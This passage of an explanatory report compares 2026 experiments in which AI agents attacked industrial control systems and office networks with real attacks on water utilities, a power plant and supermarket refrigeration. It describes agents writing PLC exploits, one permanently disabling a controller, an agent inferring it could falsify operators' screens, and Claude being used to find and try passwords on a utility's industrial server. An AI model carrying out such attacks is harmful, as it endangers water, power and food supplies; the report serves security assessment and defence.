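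Help Net Security reports that Booz Allen's agents also wrote working exploits, but does not identify the devices they targeted. Writing an exploit for an office server would be a much more familiar task for a model than writing one for a PLC. Forescout's experience suggests that the type of device matters, and Booz Allen could reveal it without naming the flaw.

Once Opus had solved the main problem, it produced two working versions of the exploit in 12 minutes. It then tried to improve on them and accidentally left the controller permanently unusable. In a plant, this would stop the attached machine and bring someone to investigate, which would thwart an attacker who wanted to stay hidden but not one who only wanted to stop production.

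The accident also supports Booz Allen's rule that a person had to approve exploits. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) points out that even a failed attack on an industrial system may interrupt essential operations. Owners who use AI agents to look for weaknesses in their own plants run the same risk, so they would be wise to test on spare equipment.

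TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that the effort and cost made such attacks impractical for criminals, while states remained a concern. Cost is the weaker reason, since a gang that expects a large ransom can easily afford $536. The need for experts is a stronger reason, but it may not last. Both models were already well behind the frontier when Forescout published, and switching from Sonnet to Opus had been enough to turn a failure into a success.

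At Forescout's rate of about $63 an hour, the 16-minute Chantilly run would have cost about $17, instead of the $3 estimated from AISI's figures.

### A hardened office network

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the office network in its December test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both got through in every completed run. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its defences.

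The result concerns ordinary IT systems, the part of the route where models got stuck in Cooling Tower. Those systems stopped two leading models in the spring, but by December two newer models could take over a much better protected office network. The accounts of the December test don't mention running either Astra model on Cooling Tower, which would be a useful next step.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was responding to the security software's alerts. Several other caveats also mean that the models had it easier than a real attacker would:

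- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections because they did not work well on its simulated machines.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The goal was narrow: to recover one administrator's stored password data.
- An error in a router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The router error matters most for a comparison with Chantilly. In a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI acknowledged that the models had in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise". The models still had no login credentials. The test therefore shows that they could take over a hardened network from inside, but not that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

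Other features of the test may have held the models back. The models had no internet access, and the network had no real users to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a working company. AISI also thinks that a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results, which it describes as a minimum for what the models can do.

Haigh cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he said many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, and he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

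The result is evidence that a well-run office network may not keep AI agents away from a plant's machinery. It does not show whether the Astra models could get past a firewall between the office and plant networks, or a one-way gateway.

### The experiments side by side

The experiments differ most in what the models had at the start and in what people did during the runs.

| Experiment | Equipment | What the models received | What people did during the runs | Models named? | Runs reported |
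|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen, October | Real plant equipment in a laboratory network | Address ranges and general directions | Approved exploits and physical actions | No (two models) | None |
| Frenos, October | Simulated | Target details, starting access, possible actions, goal | No steering reported; plans checked in simulation | No (ten models) | 2,520 plans, 576 simulated runs |
| Forescout, September | Real PLCs | A working exploit for a similar PLC | Steered the model past dead ends | Yes (two) | One successful adaptation |
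| PLCBench, August | Four real PLCs, simulated processes | Controller's address, process description, goal, some readings | Nothing | Yes (five) | 240 |
| AISI's Cooling Tower, spring | Simulated network and control system | Access to the network | No steering reported | Yes | 10 for the version that succeeded |
| AISI's Zero Energy, December | Simulated office network, no plant | Goal and network access, no logins | No steering reported | Yes (three) | 23 completed by the two Astra models |

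Booz Allen's test is the most realistic in the table because it is the only one in which agents went through a network to reach real machinery. PLCBench is the easiest for another team to check, because it names its models, repeats every task and scores the runs by fixed rules. However, its agents started at the controller, skipping the steps needed to reach it.

The dates also affect the comparison. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend. The PLCBench result for GPT-5.5 therefore probably understates what the best models of October or December could do with the same controllers. Averaging the six results would be misleading, because a failure in April is weak evidence about a model released in the autumn.

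None of these experiments tested human attackers on the same target and under the same conditions as the AI agents. The closest comparison is a 48-hour industrial security contest that Dragos, an OT security company, held in 2025 for more than 1,000 teams. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, report that their AI agent ranked in the top ten. It had to analyse malware, examine network traffic and take software apart to see how it works. Agents could evidently compete with good human teams at such tasks a year before the Chantilly test. But AISI warns that such challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

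### Why some attacks took minutes and others hours

The 16-minute run in Chantilly is consistent with the 15.4-hour median in Zero Energy, because the Chantilly agents could rely mostly on known methods while the Zero Energy models had to devise new ones. Forescout and PLCBench show the same difference between known and new methods on controllers alone, with no office network. Forescout's researchers and their models needed eight and a half hours to adapt an exploit to one PLC. The PLCBench agents, which used ordinary commands, took about half an hour per run on average, including failed runs.

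Time limits also explain part of the gap. PLCBench stopped every run after an hour, so a slow success would have counted as a failure. Under that limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored zero out of 12 in Zero Energy, because its fastest run took more than five hours.

The choice between a single run and a median also matters. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run in Zero Energy took about a third of its median time. If the 16-minute run was also the fastest of several, and times in Chantilly varied as much, a typical run there would have taken about 45 minutes. This is only a guess because the networks were so different, but the longer time would matter to a security team that needs 50 minutes to respond.

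An attack on a real plant could include both kinds of work. An agent might spend 15 hours getting through a well-protected office network and then need only a few minutes in a control zone full of default passwords. Defenders would then have their best chance to stop it while it was still in the office network, and a team that takes 50 minutes to respond would have plenty of time if it noticed the intrusion at that stage. If the office network also had default passwords, the attack might be over before the team had decided what to do.

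## Attacks on real plants and the part AI played in them

In January 2026, nine months before Booz Allen published its test, an AI model tried to get into the industrial systems of a real water utility but could not get past the login page. Attackers disrupted equipment later that year in the United States, Britain and France, but nobody has shown that they used AI.

### A water utility in Monterrey

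Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign in late February. They asked the OT security company Dragos for help with one victim, the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts written by AI. Investigators rarely have evidence this good, because they usually see only the traces left on the victim's computers.

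The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and refine the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the collected data and write up the results in Spanish. In January, with the utility's office network already compromised, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that linked the industrial systems to the office network, recognised what it was and rated it a valuable target. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords, including default ones. None worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

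WaterISAC, the American water industry's security information centre, reports in its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) that the attacker had not explicitly asked for industrial systems. Dragos adds that the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of such systems, so the model supplied that knowledge.

Recognising the server was probably not very hard. A control engineer would have known it at a glance, and any hacker could have looked up the product's name. But a thief who wants personal records and has several government networks to search has little reason to look up one odd server at a water company. Claude may have helped as much by checking a server the hacker might have skipped as by knowing what it was.

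It is unclear how close the attacker came to the pumps. The server ran a platform for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment, much like the SCADA gateway in Chantilly, but Dragos does not say what an intruder could have done after logging in. The platform might have accepted commands, or the utility might have used it only to collect readings.

Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to develop the tools from days or weeks to hours, but like Booz Allen, it had no human team to compare against. It had not seen real attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and it judged that the models offered no new ways of attacking industrial equipment. Dragos also concludes that owners need to monitor their industrial networks, a service it sells. Its findings about the limits of AI do less to help its sales, but they date from May and concern models from the previous winter.

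When Bloomberg reported the wider campaign in February, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had banned the accounts involved. OpenAI also said its models had refused requests that broke its rules. That seems to conflict with Dragos's finding that GPT models processed the collected data, though the models may have refused some requests and carried out others that looked harmless.

Anthropic had described a similar misuse in November 2025. A group that it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* reports that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, but sometimes invented login credentials. A person or a better harness is needed to correct an agent that makes up a password and treats it as valid.

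### Water systems in the United States

Attackers hit control systems at more than 30 community water utilities in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026. The state's IT agency confirmed the attacks in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). In the city of Braham, the attackers shut down the well and the treatment plant until operators restored service. Other towns lost some automatic controls but kept the water running by hand, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Michigan later disclosed attacks on nine of its own systems.

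By 30 July the FBI and the EPA knew of disrupted facilities in at least seven states. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, as Turan reported in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (2026). Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Lyngaas reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026) that some utilities told customers to boil their water. The number of affected states later rose to more than a dozen.

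The attackers reached PLCs that utilities had connected directly to the internet, and they changed settings so that operators could no longer see or control their equipment. An attacker can lock an operator out of a controller without knowing what the controller does, but someone who wanted to overfill a particular tank would have to know which value to change, as the agents in the PLCBench experiment did.

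Other attackers had already gone further. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) summarises CISA's advice about related attacks on PLCs, in which intruders altered control programs, falsified the data on operators' screens and disabled alarms and shutdown logic. An agent in Chantilly inferred that it could falsify the data on operators' screens, but attackers had evidently already done so in real plants. Mondaq's summary does not mention AI.

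The FBI and the EPA have not named a culprit. The security company Tenable suspects CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran, because the attacks resemble the group's earlier ones. CyberAv3ngers and a second group, APT IRAN, later claimed the Minnesota attack, but such groups gain publicity even from false claims. Turan notes that investigators were also considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity. On 20 August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described the link to Iran as a suspicion.

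No official has publicly attributed the water attacks to AI. In September, Jason Bilnoski, a senior FBI official, was asked a question that touched on the Iran-linked attacks and said that criminals' use of AI to make attacks more efficient was "happening now". The FBI later clarified that he had not been referring directly to the water systems (Combs, 2026, *FBI working with private sector and US allies to respond*).

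### A British generator and French freezers

A British power plant was also offline for four days in July. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name the site (Help Net Security, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, 2026). It was apparently a small gas generator, according to ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant*. The government said the wider energy system was never at risk.

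The link to Iran comes from The Telegraph's unnamed sources. No official has attributed the incident to AI, and nobody has published how the attackers got in, so it is weak evidence about AI either way. The four days may reflect serious damage, or the owner may have spent most of that time checking that it was safe to restart.

On 11 and 12 October, days after Booz Allen's report appeared, attackers warmed refrigerators and freezers at about 700 sites in France, mostly supermarkets. They started endless defrost cycles while disabling the temperature alarms, according to a statement by the Paris prosecutor quoted in The Standard's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges*. Shops threw away millions of euros' worth of food, and overheating equipment caused fires at about 15 locations, according to Information Age's *Routers, home appliances at risk after fridge hacks,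 warns EU*.

On 9 November the French foreign minister blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards. France is seeking arrest warrants for three Iranians, two of them leaders of a military hacking unit called Shahid Kaveh, which often uses the name CyberAv3ngers, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026). Iran denies involvement. Another country could fake the published evidence, which is mainly the attackers' use of Persian and of network addresses in Iran, though the intelligence agencies may have more. No government has yet said who did the same to shops in at least nine other European countries on 2 November.

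Officials have gone further in ruling out AI here than in the other cases. "This wasn't an AI attack," said Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace agreed that there was no evidence of AI and that the techniques had not required it. Darktrace sells AI-based defences, so it would have more to gain from saying the opposite. When Hindustan Times reported on the November attacks, the investigators had not said whether AI played a part.

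| Attack | Date (2026) | Physical effect | Blamed for it | Known part of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility | January | None known | Nobody | Claude found the industrial server and tried to log in |
| American water utilities | From 26 July | Lost control, low pressure, flooding | Iran-linked groups, by researchers and the press | None |
| British gas generator | July | Four days offline | Iranian hackers, by the press | None |
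| French supermarkets | 11–12 October | Spoiled food, fires | Revolutionary Guards, by France | None |
| Shops elsewhere in Europe | 2 November | Spoiled food | Nobody | None |

"None" in the last column doesn't rule out the use of AI. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne told Reuters that an attacker who logs in to an exposed control panel leaves almost nothing behind. The panel may record a login and a new temperature, but it can't record whether a person or a model chose the shop. Dragos could describe Claude's role in Monterrey only because Gambit had recovered the attacker's files.

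### The FBI's warning of 5 December

On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers were using AI tools for various stages of an intrusion, with limited human involvement. It had seen such campaigns since at least October, and their targets included critical infrastructure. The FBI told organisations to focus on exposed online services, portals for employees and suppliers, and cloud systems, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. These are on the office side of a company, and the article does not mention control systems.

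An earlier FBI advisory concerned one such tool, Artex, made for testing network security. The FBI found that it could cut the time from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to under three hours. Hackers had used it since at least August in many sectors, including energy and manufacturing, according to Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*. However, attacks on energy companies often target email and customer records, and the advisory's examples involve a financial firm and cloud accounts.

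The warning still matters to plant owners. An intruder with privileged access to a manufacturer's office network is in roughly the same position as the Monterrey attacker was in January, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

### Evidence that expertise has been the obstacle

If a shortage of expertise has been holding attackers back, Booz Allen's claim that AI reduces the need for expertise should seriously worry plant owners.

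Attacks on machinery have been rare compared with attacks on offices. After saboteurs hit renewable energy plants and other targets in Poland on 29 December 2025, CERT Polska, the country's cyber response team, noted that public reports rarely describe attacks that affect both IT and physical equipment. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* called the sabotage a significant escalation. Criminals get into office networks every day, including many at companies with plants. Most intruders may leave the machinery alone because they don't recognise it or don't know what to do with it.

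The Monterrey case is the best evidence from a real attack for this explanation. An attacker with no apparent industrial knowledge tried passwords on an industrial platform because an AI model had pointed out the platform. The laboratory results in Chantilly suggest what could have happened if one of the passwords had worked.

A claim by the OT security company Claroty offers some further support. Claroty had found weaknesses in the two main brands of refrigeration controller weeks before the attacks, and said it could exploit them in under 30 minutes with a common AI tool. But its staff are experts who already knew where the weaknesses were. A fairer test would give the same tool to somebody who had never seen a refrigeration controller.

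The crudeness of this year's attacks also suggests that the attackers lacked process knowledge. In Athens, an attacker set a butcher's refrigeration unit to 150°C, which no refrigerator is likely to reach. The technician needed two hours to regain control, and the meat was unharmed. An attacker who understood the unit might have chosen a believable temperature that spoiled the meat slowly and unnoticed. But an absurd temperature was the better choice if the attackers wanted publicity.

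Such attacks may be rare for other reasons, too. Criminals can demand a ransom for stolen or locked data without touching a plant's machinery, and governments may hold back because they fear retaliation. The Iranian unit that France blames had already hacked industrial devices in several American states in 2023 and 2024, long before the current AI models existed. It caused little disruption and mostly left political messages. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and the large attacks came in the months that followed. If Iran was behind them, the war explains their timing well, even if AI played no part.

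### Evidence that the targets were already easy

The supermarket attacks required almost no industrial expertise. An engineer at the French firm Synacktiv told AFP that most such refrigeration systems in the West have a web page where anyone with the password can set the temperature. An intruder can see from the page what the equipment does. Britain's cyber chief, Richard Horne, said the French fridges were connected directly to the internet with default passwords.

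The number of sites isn't evidence of AI use either. If a person needed ten minutes per site, 700 sites would take about 117 hours, so ten people could finish in about 12 hours. An ordinary script could do it much faster, because many of the shops used the same few products. The Minnesota attackers had two days for 30-odd utilities, which is less than one an hour.

People with modest skills have been attacking industrial systems for some time. Forescout, which also studied AI-adapted exploits for PLCs, has counted more than 20 confirmed attacks on refrigeration systems in 2026, many of them linked to pro-Russian activist groups. American prosecutors have accused a Ukrainian woman of belonging to a group that disabled the refrigeration at a meatpacking plant in 2024 and ruined more than 900 kilograms of meat.

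Small water utilities are similarly exposed. Tenable says some run their plants through consumer remote-access programs or leave controllers open to the internet, and that they typically have no dedicated OT security staff. An attacker who finds such a controller doesn't have to cross an office network, identify a gateway or get past a firewall, steps that took up much of the agents' effort in Chantilly. AI can save this attacker some time, but probably not much.

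AI could still make easy attacks more common. A script works well on 700 control pages only if they are similar, whereas an agent can read each page and work out what to change. David Liebenberg of Cisco Talos, a security research group, told Combs that AI was making it easier for would-be criminals to get started, and that even unsophisticated attacks can have a large psychological effect.

Easy targets explain the attacks that have caused physical effects so far better than AI does. French and British officials have blamed weak passwords and exposed equipment for the supermarket attacks, and American agencies describe the same weaknesses in the water sector. AI may matter much more for plants that an attacker can reach only through an office network. There the attacker has to notice the industrial systems and then understand them, and Claude did at least the first for the Monterrey attacker.

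AI may play a larger part in attacks as owners disconnect the easiest targets. Forescout found nearly 5,000 Danfoss refrigeration systems online in the week before the November attacks, and Rapid7 counted nearly 1,000 afterwards. The two companies may have counted differently, but many retailers took equipment offline after the French attacks. Attackers who can no longer find an open control page will have to go through the office network, where a model is most useful, or give up.

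If a group with no industrial experience physically disrupted a plant whose control systems were well separated from other networks, that would be strong evidence that AI had made up for attackers' lack of expertise. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack. Investigators might not recognise one without the attacker's files or the AI company's records.
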